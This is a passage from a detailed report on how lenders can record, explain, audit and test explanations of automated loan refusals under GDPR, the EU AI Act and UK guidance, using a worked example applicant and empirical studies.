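| Choose and validate the explanation method | Development team | The team uses whatever came with the software | Decide what the letter must help people do, then test methods against that |
| Fix the reference case | Product manager | Staff pick a different one for each applicant | Write one rule for everybody and require sign-off to change it |
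| Record each decision | Development team | The log omits the model version or cut-off | Rebuild a sample of old decisions from the log alone |
| Secure the provider's help | Product manager and compliance team | The provider replaces the model without warning | Put access to old versions in the contract |
| Appoint an owner for the whole process | Senior management | Each department thinks another will reply | Name one person who answers for late or wrong letters |

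Record-keeping deserves the most attention because nobody can do it afterwards. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observe that companies often log the inputs and outputs of an AI service, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds that shaped the result. For the refused loan, such a log would show four entries, a score of 9.5 and a refusal, but not whether the missed payment changed the decision. Without that payment the score would be 6.5, so the loan would still be refused if the cut-off was 6 but approved if it was 7.5.

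A usable record for this applicant might look like this (the details are made up to fit the example):

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Credit history | 14 months; the model treats less than 36 as short |
| Utilisation | 88%, from £4,400 owed on a £5,000 limit; the model treats more than 50% as high |
| Delinquency | One missed payment, in March 2026 |
| Inquiries | Five in six months; the model counts more than two against the applicant |
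| Source | Credit agency file, 11 October 2026 |
| Model version, cut-off and score | 4.2; 6; 9.5 |
| Explanation method and reference case | Version and settings of each |
| What people did | Nothing before the refusal |

The record includes the balance and the limit as well as the percentage, because either could be wrong. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the ICO also recommends an audit trail of the key decision points, and says organisations should understand why their system rejected any alternatives it considered.

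Data protection law doesn't allow a lender to keep all this forever. A sensible retention period lasts at least as long as the applicant has to complain or sue. When a request arrives, the lender should also stop any automatic deletion of that person's file, or it may destroy the evidence while drafting the reply.

### What the lender needs from its provider

Many lenders buy their models, but the ICO holds that an organisation that buys a system is still responsible for explaining the system's decisions. The ICO suggests that if a ready-made system can't produce explanations, the buyer may need another model alongside it.

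A second model only approximates the first, and the approximation may be poor for the applicant who is asking. Permission to run the provider's own model on altered applications is worth more. It lets the lender check any statement such as "we would have approved you with lower utilisation", and the provider doesn't have to reveal its code. The contract should also cover:

- a version number with every score, and notice before any change
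- access to each old version for as long as the lender keeps decisions made with it
- answers to technical questions within days, since the lender has to reply to the applicant within about a month
- help if an authority or court asks to see more than the applicant may.

A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, which is a reason to choose a simpler model that it can run and explain without the provider.

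A deployer takes on the provider's obligations under the AI Act if it substantially modifies someone else's system or puts it to a new high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A lender that retrains a purchased model may therefore have to answer questions it expected the seller to handle.

If the lender bought a score from a credit agency, the applicant may need an explanation from each. The Research Institute thinks the agency will probably count as the deployer of the system that produced the score. The lender should explain how it used the score and name the agency, but it shouldn't guess how the agency calculated the score.

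### From the request to the reply

The steps after a request arrives are mostly simple, but a mistake at any of them can spoil the answer:

| Step | Who is responsible | Likely failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | Customer service | Staff treat "Why was I refused?" as a general enquiry | Log and date it as a request, whatever the channel or wording |
| Confirm identity | Customer service | Staff send someone's finances to an impostor | Use the applicant's existing login, and ask for documents only if doubt remains |
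| Identify the right | Compliance team | The team rejects a request that cites the wrong law | Check every right that might apply |
| Retrieve the record | Development team | The team uses today's data or model | Rerun the saved application and confirm that the score matches |
| Generate and check the explanation | Development team | The text claims something the model doesn't do | Run the model on every change the text mentions |
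| Review the file | Credit officer with authority to change the decision | The officer approves the refusal without looking | Show the officer the source documents before the score |
| Write the reply | Case handler in the compliance team | The letter is accurate but unreadable | Have somebody outside the team read it |
| Offer correction and contest | Case handler | The letter gives a general enquiries address | Name a person and say what evidence would help |
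| Record the outcome | Compliance team | The lender keeps the letter but not what happened next | Keep the case open until any correction or review is finished |

The consumer manual has a model request that cites Article 86 of the AI Act, describes the decision and explains how it affected the applicant. Few people will write anything like it, but someone who phones the call centre to ask why the lender turned them down wants the same thing, so the lender should treat the call as a request. The Research Institute also reports that, according to several empirical studies, companies often leave requests for information unanswered or give replies that don't comply with the law.

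The Research Institute strongly recommends that applicants enclose proof of identity, such as a copy of a passport, because the company may need it. This is sensible for applicants who want to avoid delay, but the lender shouldn't require it by default. An applicant who writes from a secure online account has already shown who they are, and a passport copy is one more sensitive document for the lender to protect.

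#### Which right, and what if none applies?

BEUC and the Research Institute disagree about whether a request can fall under both the GDPR and the AI Act. BEUC reads Article 86 of the AI Act as not applying whenever the GDPR right to an explanation applies. The Research Institute considers the question unsettled and advises companies that are in doubt to assume both rights apply. If a request doesn't specify a right, the Research Institute recommends that the company answer under both, which it can do in one letter.

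The disagreement therefore makes little difference to what the lender explains in the letter, but it affects where the applicant can complain. A data protection authority enforces the GDPR, and a market surveillance authority enforces the AI Act. A lender that is unsure should name both authorities.

In the UK, the right that applies also depends on the date of the decision. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively. The compliance team should therefore go by the date of the refusal, which may be months before the date of the letter.

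When no right to an explanation applies, the Research Institute recommends replying anyway. Its model letter for such cases has a blank for the reason and a link to general information about the system. BEUC wants companies to be required to give a reasoned refusal within a short, fixed time, with enough information for the consumer to understand the decision and exercise their rights. BEUC's version is better for the applicant, who can't otherwise tell whether the company has misjudged its duty. It may also suit the lender, because once it has a checked explanation, sending it will often take less time than arguing about whether it has to.

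#### Checking and review

Before anyone drafts the letter, the development team should rerun the saved application on the saved model. If the result isn't 9.5, part of the record is wrong or missing, and an explanation based on it would describe a different decision. Once the rerun gives 9.5, the team can test the changes that the letter will mention.

For every request, an officer should also compare the four entries with the source documents. If the applicant contests the decision, the lender must reconsider it more fully. The ICO expects the reviewer to understand the system's limitations, see all the data it used, consider any new evidence and have authority to change the result. Routine spot checks don't count as reconsideration, since the applicant hasn't asked for them. The reviewer should form a view from the file before seeing the score, since the ingredient experiment suggests this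 can reduce over-reliance.

### Two letters to the same applicant

Suppose the applicant lives in the UK and writes to ask why the lender refused the loan. Here is a poor reply:

> Dear Customer,
>
> Thank you for getting in touch. We use an advanced AI system to give every customer a fair and consistent decision. It analysed your information using decision trees and gave the most weight to delinquency and recent inquiries. Our credit team has reviewed your case and confirmed the result. We cannot share more detail because our scoring methods are confidential. You are welcome to apply again when your credit profile has improved.

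And here is a better one:

> Dear [name],
>
> You asked why we refused your loan application on 12 October. A computer model estimated that the risk of your not repaying was above our limit. Nobody here looked at your application before we refused it.
>
> These entries counted against you:
>
> - You were using £4,400 of a £5,000 credit limit, or 88%. We treat anything over 50% as high.
> - Your credit history was 14 months long. We treat less than three years as short.
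> - You missed a payment in March 2026.
> - You applied for credit five times in six months. We count more than two against you.
>
> High credit use and a short history count against you only together, because borrowers with both have failed to repay us more often. We would have approved the loan if your credit use had been 50% or less, or if your history had been at least three years. Removing only the missed payment, or only the recent applications, would not have changed the decision.
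>
> Please check these entries, which came from [agency] on 11 October. If one is wrong, please send us evidence of the right figure, such as a statement, and we will correct it and decide again.
>
> If the entries are right but you disagree with the decision, you can tell [name] why at [contact details]. [Name] will review your case and can overturn the decision.
>
> If you plan to apply again, bringing your credit use down to 50% is probably the quickest way to qualify under our current rules, which may change.
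>
> Other lenders can see that you applied to us, but not that we refused you. You can ask us for a copy of your data, and you can complain to the ICO at [contact details].

The sentence in the poor letter that names the two factors with the largest Shapley values is true, but it does the most harm because, like the original notice, it leads the applicant to check the wrong entries.

Suppose the agency's file is out of date and the applicant's credit limit is actually £10,000. The better letter gives the limit as £5,000, so the applicant can see the mistake at once. A letter that gave only the 88% utilisation would have made the error harder to spot, since few people know their utilisation rate. With the correct limit, utilisation is 44%, the score falls to 5.5 and the lender approves the loan.

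The better letter ranks the entries by how much correcting each one would lower the score, which gives a different order from ranking them by Shapley value. The lender should still be able to produce the Shapley values if an authority asks for them. It also has to check the statement about past borrowers against its own repayment records, because an explanation of the model can't show that the statement is true.

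The poor letter also says that the credit team reviewed the case. Unless the lender recorded what the reviewer considered, neither the applicant nor the lender can tell whether the review was real. The lender is also wrong to refuse more detail, because a company can't use confidentiality as a reason to explain nothing.

#### How the letters compare with the official advice

A lender could fill in many of the headings in the Research Institute's model reply with phrases from the poor letter. The model reply has headings for the system's function, the type of algorithm, the weighting of the criteria and the human review, but none for what would have changed the result or how to correct an entry. The institute offers it only as a starting point. Elsewhere, the manual recommends case-specific information wherever possible, but a busy case handler is more likely to copy the model reply than to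 read the manual.

The ICO's advice fits this applicant better. Its loan example suggests telling people what data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The ICO also requires the organisation to explain how people can give their view, have a person review the decision and contest it. *What rights do people have?* (2026) warns against overly technical explanations of algorithms. The better letter therefore doesn't mention decision trees, which the Research Institute would include as part of the "processing logic". Knowing the type of model wouldn't help this applicant do anything.

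BEUC wants more than either letter provides. It thinks an explanation should help consumers recognise possible breaches of the AI Act, such as poor data or ineffective human oversight, so that they can base a complaint on it. This is a reasonable aim, but describing the lender's validation tests in the letter would make the utilisation figure harder to find. The lender could put that material on a second page or behind a link. The ICO and the Turing Institute similarly suggest presenting explanations in layers.

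### When the usual process doesn't fit

#### A person made part of the decision

The better letter can say that nobody looked at the application, but most replies will be more complicated. A 2024 Bank of England survey, cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), found that only 2% of automated decision-making uses in UK finance were fully autonomous.

If an officer was involved, an attribution explains the model's recommendation but not necessarily the decision. The officer may have refused the loan because a payslip looked wrong, and the letter then has to give that reason too. Officers should write down their reasons when they decide, because an officer who tries to remember them a month later, with the model's explanation on the screen, may give a plausible but inaccurate account.

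The Research Institute proposes that the company report whether a person could have corrected the system's output and whether they did. It also suggests rating the system's influence as low, medium or high. The rating adds little, because the company grades itself and the person affected can't check the grade. A statement such as "The model recommended refusal, and an officer agreed after reading your payslips" tells a loan applicant more and is easier to verify.

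Companies may also overstate how much checking people do. In another survey cited in the ICO's document, 67% of organisations that use AI reported checking its outputs significantly. But A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO examined more than 30 employers' use of automated recruitment tools and found critical deficiencies in their safeguards, risk assessments and transparency. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but a letter should say that a person reviewed the decision only if the file contains evidence of the review.

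#### The records no longer exist

Some requests will arrive after the lender has lost or deleted part of the record. What it can still explain depends on what is missing:

| What survives | What the lender can honestly offer |
|---|---|
| The entries and score, but not the model | The recorded values and any explanation saved at the time, with no new claims about what would have changed the result |
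| The model, but not the entries | A general account of how the model works, and a rerun if the applicant or credit agency can supply the old values |
| Neither | An admission that it can't explain the decision, and a new decision on current information |

A lender that has lost the record of a refusal should tell the applicant so. It should not run the applicant's current data through the current model and present the result as the reason for the refusal. The letter would look complete, but it would not explain the decision the lender made. Offering a new decision, with a person involved, would be useful to the applicant even though it doesn't answer the original question.

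#### The model has changed

Jankov and Piernot warn that a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn, because providers update their models and the surrounding inputs and rules change. If this happens after a refusal, the lender has to use the old model and cut-off to check whether the refusal was right, and base any advice about applying again on the new ones.

Suppose the lender lowers its cut-off from 6 to 5 in November, before the applicant reports the error in the credit limit. The corrected score is 5.5, so the lender should have approved the loan under October's rules. If a case handler runs the corrected file through the current system, the system will refuse the loan again, and the lender will wrongly tell the applicant that the error made no difference.

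An applicant whose entries were all correct needs new advice after the change, because lowering utilisation would no longer be enough by itself.

#### The explanation involves other people's data

Some kinds of explanation reveal information about other customers. A similar-case explanation may describe a real borrower. A comparison with a reference case may do the same if the lender chose an actual approved applicant as the reference, but the lender can avoid this by building an artificial reference case before launch.

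The Research Institute's business manual allows data about third parties only in aggregated form or as statistics, while its consumer manual requires the company to make the data anonymous. Aggregation is the safer rule because a record without a name can still identify someone if it describes an unusual job in a small town. To illustrate how a decision works, the institute suggests comparing fictitious people. It has insurance policies in mind, but the method would also suit loans.

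If the missed payment was on an account that the applicant held jointly with a former partner, the letter has to identify the account so that the applicant can check it, but it doesn't need to mention the partner's other debts.

#### The lender finds an error while answering

A case handler who checks the entries against the source documents may find the wrong credit limit before the applicant does. The lender should then stop drafting an explanation of the refusal, correct the entry and decide again. It should still tell the applicant what the original decision relied on and what was wrong with it, partly because the same error may be affecting their applications elsewhere. It should also report the error to the credit agency.

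The next step depends on where the error came from. One outdated limit may affect only one person, but if the lender's software has been reading every limit from the wrong column, the lender has probably refused other people who should have got loans. It needs to find them without waiting for them to ask.

Sometimes the decision is right but the explanation software is faulty. The loan decisions then stand, but the lender should send corrected letters, because the earlier ones may have led people to check the wrong entries.

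### What it costs, and when to explain without being asked

In 2019, ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions* reported on industry discussions held by the ICO and the Turing Institute. Participants were generally confident that they could explain AI decisions technically, and worried more about cost, commercial secrets and people gaming the system. Cost is still a fair concern, but their confidence looks misplaced now, because producing an explanation is much easier than knowing whether it is right.

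Good figures for the cost of answering requests are hard to find. The ICO estimates that its draft guidance will cost each organisation £111, but this covers only the three hours and ten minutes it takes to read. The ICO lists record-keeping and handling requests as further costs but gives no figures for them.

The Research Institute and the ICO both accept that effort should vary with the stakes. The institute would require more information where the likely harm is more serious. The ICO's *Policies and procedures* adds that organisations are likely to need more detail where people wouldn't expect the processing. A refused mortgage therefore deserves more of an officer's time than a refused €10-a-month phone contract. But proportionality is a poor reason not to save the entries, model version and cut-off, because storing them costs little per decision and a lender can't know in advance which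 refusal will turn out to be serious. The same ICO guidance recommends keeping a reference number, a time stamp and a link to each explanation sent, which also costs little.

Explaining every refusal automatically could even save money. Let *N* be the number of refusals in a year and *h* the cost of handling one request. If automatic explanations reduce the share of people who ask from *r* to *r*′, they pay for themselves when their yearly cost *F* satisfies

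$$F < N\,h\,(r - r')$$

For example, suppose the lender refuses 20,000 applications a year, each request for an explanation costs £50 to answer, and clearer refusal letters cut the share of refused applicants who ask from 3% to 1%. The lender would answer 400 fewer requests, so it could spend up to £20,000 a year on the clearer letters without losing money. The ICO says that clear explanations reduce unnecessary requests but gives no measurements. Clear explanations may also prompt more people to report errors, which would raise the lender's costs for a good reason.

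Opinions differ on how much companies should tell people before they ask. The Research Institute wants companies to mention the right to an explanation as early as possible and again in the decision notice, but to explain the decision only on request. BEUC wants companies to explain every automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects without being asked. The ICO already treats this as a duty in the UK for decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

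BEUC has the better argument about refused loans. A notice that mentions a right to an explanation mostly helps people who already suspect that something is wrong. The applicant with the outdated credit limit has no reason to suspect an error until they see the figure. The same applies to someone who gets the loan at a higher interest rate because of an incorrect entry, since they may never think of the decision as unfavourable.

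One faulty template for automatic letters can mislead thousands of people before anybody notices. The lender should use fixed wording and have software check every number and every claimed change against the decision record before a letter goes out. Its officers should keep their time for people who reply.

Some of this work can happen before the decision. The ICO recommends giving people secure online access to their data where possible, partly so that they can check it. If the application form had shown the applicant the £5,000 limit and asked whether it was right, the lender might not have had to explain the refusal.

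## Checking the quality of the answers

A lender can answer every request on time without explaining anything. The poor letter to the applicant could have gone out the same afternoon, while the better one took longer to prepare, so the poor letter would have ranked higher in a report that counted only replies and response times. *GDPR* (2020), a study of requests to 341 organisations for personal data, found that 88.6% of those that handled the request met the deadline, taking 16.4 days on average. But many sent files that were hard to interpret and came with no guide.

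Delays can harm applicants, so response time is worth tracking. The lender needs other measures to tell whether its letters are true, whether people understand them, and whether acting on them works.

### Auditing letters already sent

The auditor should take a random sample of the letters the lender sent in a period, rerun each saved application on the saved model, and compare each result with its letter. Because the lender's interests can conflict with the applicant's, the team that writes the letters shouldn't choose the sample.

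The auditor has to define a failure before looking at any letters. As Shanklin and colleagues showed, the same notice can pass one measure of faithfulness and fail another. For the loan letters, a reasonable definition would count any of these as a failure:

- A value in the letter differs from the saved record.
- A change that the letter says would have led to approval doesn't do so when the auditor runs the model.
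- The applicant would still be refused after changing everything the letter names.
- The letter leaves out an entry whose correction alone would have led to approval.

The last two tests measure usefulness, and they are still needed after the auditor has checked that the reasons are true. In Arunkumar V's study of language models, 17,859 explanations gave at least one complete and correct reason for a refusal that had several. In 37% of these, the person would still have been refused after changing everything the explanation cited. The lender's original notice passes the third test because removing both the delinquency and the inquiries lowers the score to 4, but it fails the fourth because it omits utilisation and credit history. A letter could pass both tests by listing every entry in the file, so the auditor should also count the listed entries that had no effect.

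If a share *p* of all letters are faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 5% and *n* at 59, this is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.8%. So if 59 letters show no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Each failure weakens the conclusion:

| Failures found | Upper bound on the failure rate, from 59 letters | Sample needed to show a rate below 5% |
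|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 59 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 93 |
| 2 | 10.3% | 124 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 153 |

The auditor should choose a row of the last column before checking any letters. Suppose the auditor finds one failure in 59 letters and then checks another 34, hoping the lender will pass with one failure in 93. A lender with a true failure rate of 5% would pass this two-stage test 7.5% of the time, so the confidence is only 92.5%.

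Checking 59 letters and allowing no failures would also reject many good lenders. A lender with a failure rate of 1% would pass only 55% of the time. With 153 letters and up to three failures allowed, it would pass 93% of the time.

These figures hold only if the auditor notices every failure. The lender can check this by planting faulty letters in the sample. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, a clean sample of 59 supports an upper bound of about 6.2% on the failure rate.

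#### Rare groups

Suppose 3% of letters go to self-employed applicants, and all of those letters are wrong. The overall failure rate could still be 3%, so the statement that it is below 5% would be true. A sample of 59 letters would contain fewer than two of these on average, and none 17% of the time.

Each group that might have its own problems therefore needs its own sample of 59. These groups include joint applicants, people with short credit files and people who receive a translated letter. Men and women also need separate samples, because the language models that misreported SHAP tables made more errors about women. Small groups need somewhat smaller samples. If only 100 people in a group received a letter, checking 45 letters and finding no failures rules out five or more faulty letters with 95% confidence.

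Consumer Finance Monitor (2025) reports that US examiners suggested a secondary review of all adverse action notices, not just a sample. But a reviewer with thousands of notices to read will probably not look closely at many, so a lender may do better to check every notice with software and carefully audit a sample.

### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

An audit of letters doesn't show whether a different explanation tool would have found better reasons. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research organisation, compared nine tools for credit notices in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). Five came from technology companies, and the researchers built the other four from open-source software. For each of 3,000 refused credit-card applicants, each tool had to name the four features that did most to cause the refusal.

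Nobody knew the right answers, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In one, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the similar applicant too. In the other, they improved the four features and recorded how often the model then approved the applicant. These are the averages for the complex models, which used hundreds of features:

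| How the tool chose features | Similar applicants approved (lower is better) | Refusals reversed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

LIME was barely better than chance here. It did much better on a simple logistic regression, where it beat SHAP on the second test (16% against 9%). Small choices also affected the results. Two of the SHAP tools ranked features only by the size of their contribution, regardless of whether they raised or lowered the risk, so they could name something that had counted in the applicant's favour. For these tools, 15% to 24% of similar applicants were approved.

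The loan example shows that SHAP's good average doesn't guarantee a good explanation for every applicant. The lender would approve three of the four kinds of applicant who share the delinquency and inquiries named in the original notice, but only one of the four kinds who share the short history and high utilisation named in the other. The original notice, which is based on Shapley values, is therefore worse on this test.

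For the complex models, even the tools that chose the features with the largest positive SHAP values agreed on an average of only 1.8 of the four features. Grouping similar features raised the average to about 2.3.

The researchers also asked companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. The suggestions worked for 80% of applicants under the logistic regression, 36% under a boosted-tree model, and 27% under a neural network. One tool succeeded for 98% of applicants under the boosted trees, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per person, too many to be useful in a letter.

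Blattner and colleagues couldn't test the notices themselves, because the data provider had hidden the names of some features and few of the companies turned features into reasons for customers, so the results are weak evidence about what applicants would learn from the notices. They are good evidence, though, that a lender should test its tool against random features.

### Testing letters on readers

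A lender can begin with interviews. For its *Disclosure Testing Report*, the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB) had sample notices about loan payments tested in two rounds of interviews and revised in between. Interviews show where people get stuck, but they involve too few people to show which of two letters works better.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran a much larger test, reported in *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 8,860 UK adults to one of four kinds of letter about imaginary credit applications. Each person judged five decisions, three of which were wrongful refusals. In one, the lender had used incorrect data. In the other two, the algorithm relied too heavily on one factor or ignored a relevant one.

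| Letter | Challenged wrong data | Challenged over-reliance | Challenged ignored factor | Felt confident challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Factors used and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Factors, averages and data sources | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, plus the decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but missed more of its bad decisions. They were also better at naming the most important factor, by 16 to 18 percentage points, so testing only whether people could name that factor would have favored the letters that left them worse at spotting bad decisions. Belton and colleagues suspect that people who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether the lender had followed it and stopped asking whether it made sense.

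The figures for wrong data are probably higher than they would be in real life, because the researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make errors and showed them the applicant's true details beside the letter. The overall scores also need careful interpretation, because someone who challenged every refusal would have judged four of the five decisions correctly, or 80%, and the best letter's average was 82%.

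For its own letters, the lender should recruit people like those it refuses, including people with little experience of credit. Each participant gets a letter and the imaginary applicant's bank statement. The letter gives the credit limit as £5,000 and the statement gives it as £10,000, but nobody mentions that there may be an error. The participant then answers three questions in their own words:

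1. Why did the lender refuse the loan?
2. Is anything in the letter wrong?
3. What would you do next?

A good answer to the third question is to send the lender the statement. Some participants should get a letter with no error, to measure how many people report mistakes that aren't there.

To compare two letters, the lender randomly assigns each person one of them. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives 2,215 people per letter as the sample needed to detect a difference of 5 percentage points, after allowing for several comparisons. A lender comparing only two letters needs about 170 people per letter to detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who find the error. If 85 of 170 people find it with one letter and 111 of 170 with the other, the improvement is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 26 points.

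The lender can then send both versions to real applicants at random and count the errors that applicants get corrected. This takes more people because errors are rare. If one letter leads 2% of refused applicants to report a real error and the other leads 3% to do so, detecting the difference takes about 3,800 applicants per letter. A lender with 20,000 refusals a year would need about five months.

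### Requests, corrections, contests and reversals

These rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because each can have more than one cause. Few requests for an explanation may mean that the refusal letters are clear, or that people don't know they can ask. An interview study described in *SoK* (2023) found that some large companies receive fewer than 100 requests for personal data a year, but that number is a poor measure of how satisfied their customers are.

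A high correction rate may mean that the letters help people find errors, or that the credit agency's data have got worse. The lender should separately count the corrections that change a decision. For example, correcting only one of the entries named in the original notice would not change the decision about our applicant.

Fewer challenges can mean that more wrong decisions go unchallenged. In the FCA experiment, people who saw all the available data challenged about 57% of refusals, and people who also saw the decision rule challenged about 47%. Nearly all of the drop was in challenges to wrong refusals. A lender that tracked only complaints and confidence would have chosen the letter with the rule.

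The reversal rate, meaning the share of contested decisions that the lender overturns, is the hardest to interpret. The invented lender that refused 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, would see these rates for its three letters:

| Letter | Refusals contested | Contests that succeed | Wrongful refusals put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Reassuring | 30% | 5% | 30% |
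| Informative | 22.5% | 15.6% | 70% |

The reversal rate is the same with no explanation as with the reassuring letter, although the reassuring letter leaves more mistakes uncorrected. The rate triples with the informative letter, which a manager could easily take as a sign that the lender's decisions had got worse. It would also fall if reviewers upheld every refusal. The rate is imprecise when there are few contests. For example, 4 reversals in 80 contests is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 12%.

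The last column is the one that matters, but the lender can't calculate it from contests alone. It also has to check a random sample of the uncontested refusals against the source documents. With the reassuring letter, about 5% of the 700 uncontested refusals would be wrong, or 35 people. Another 15 people contested successfully, so the lender wrongly refused 50 people in total and corrected 30% of those refusals.

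### What outsiders have found

Outside researchers usually test replies by sending requests. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance*, Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020) had customers ask seven insurers how they set premiums. Together, the insurers held 90–95% of the Swedish home insurance market. According to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), three of the seven said nothing about the basic workings of the insurance, and another three replies were late without a legitimate reason. Setting the premiums may not have involved automated decisions, so the insurers may have had to explain less than a lender would.

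*Explaining automated decision-making* (2022) extended the method to 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, and again found omissions. It also found that differences between language versions of the GDPR could lead companies to interpret their duty differently.

Studies of requests for personal data, which are easier to answer than requests for an explanation, have similar results. In an earlier study cited by *Lessons in VCR Repair* (2023), most of the 38 businesses failed to disclose all the relevant data. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) found that none of the major online services it examined met every requirement.

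Regulators can also look at the process behind the replies. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right of access by controllers* (2025) describes a coordinated exercise by European data protection authorities involving 1,185 organisations. The problems they found included undocumented procedures, unfounded demands for identity documents and overuse of exceptions, according to heise online's *GDPR*. Sidley's *EDPB Adopts Report on GDPR Right of Access* (2025) says the EDPB report advises handling requests case by case. This advice applies even more to explanations.

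A customer can see that a reply is late or empty, but usually can't tell whether it is complete or true. *Amplifying Privacy* (2021) makes this point about single replies and describes how pooling them can help. In the OpenSCHUFA project, pooled requests from many people helped show that Germany's leading credit-scoring agency was breaking the rules on access. But volunteers aren't a random sample of customers, so 59 faultless replies to volunteers wouldn't show that the failure rate is below 5%. To establish that, an outside auditor needs the lender's full list of letters, the saved records and access to the model.
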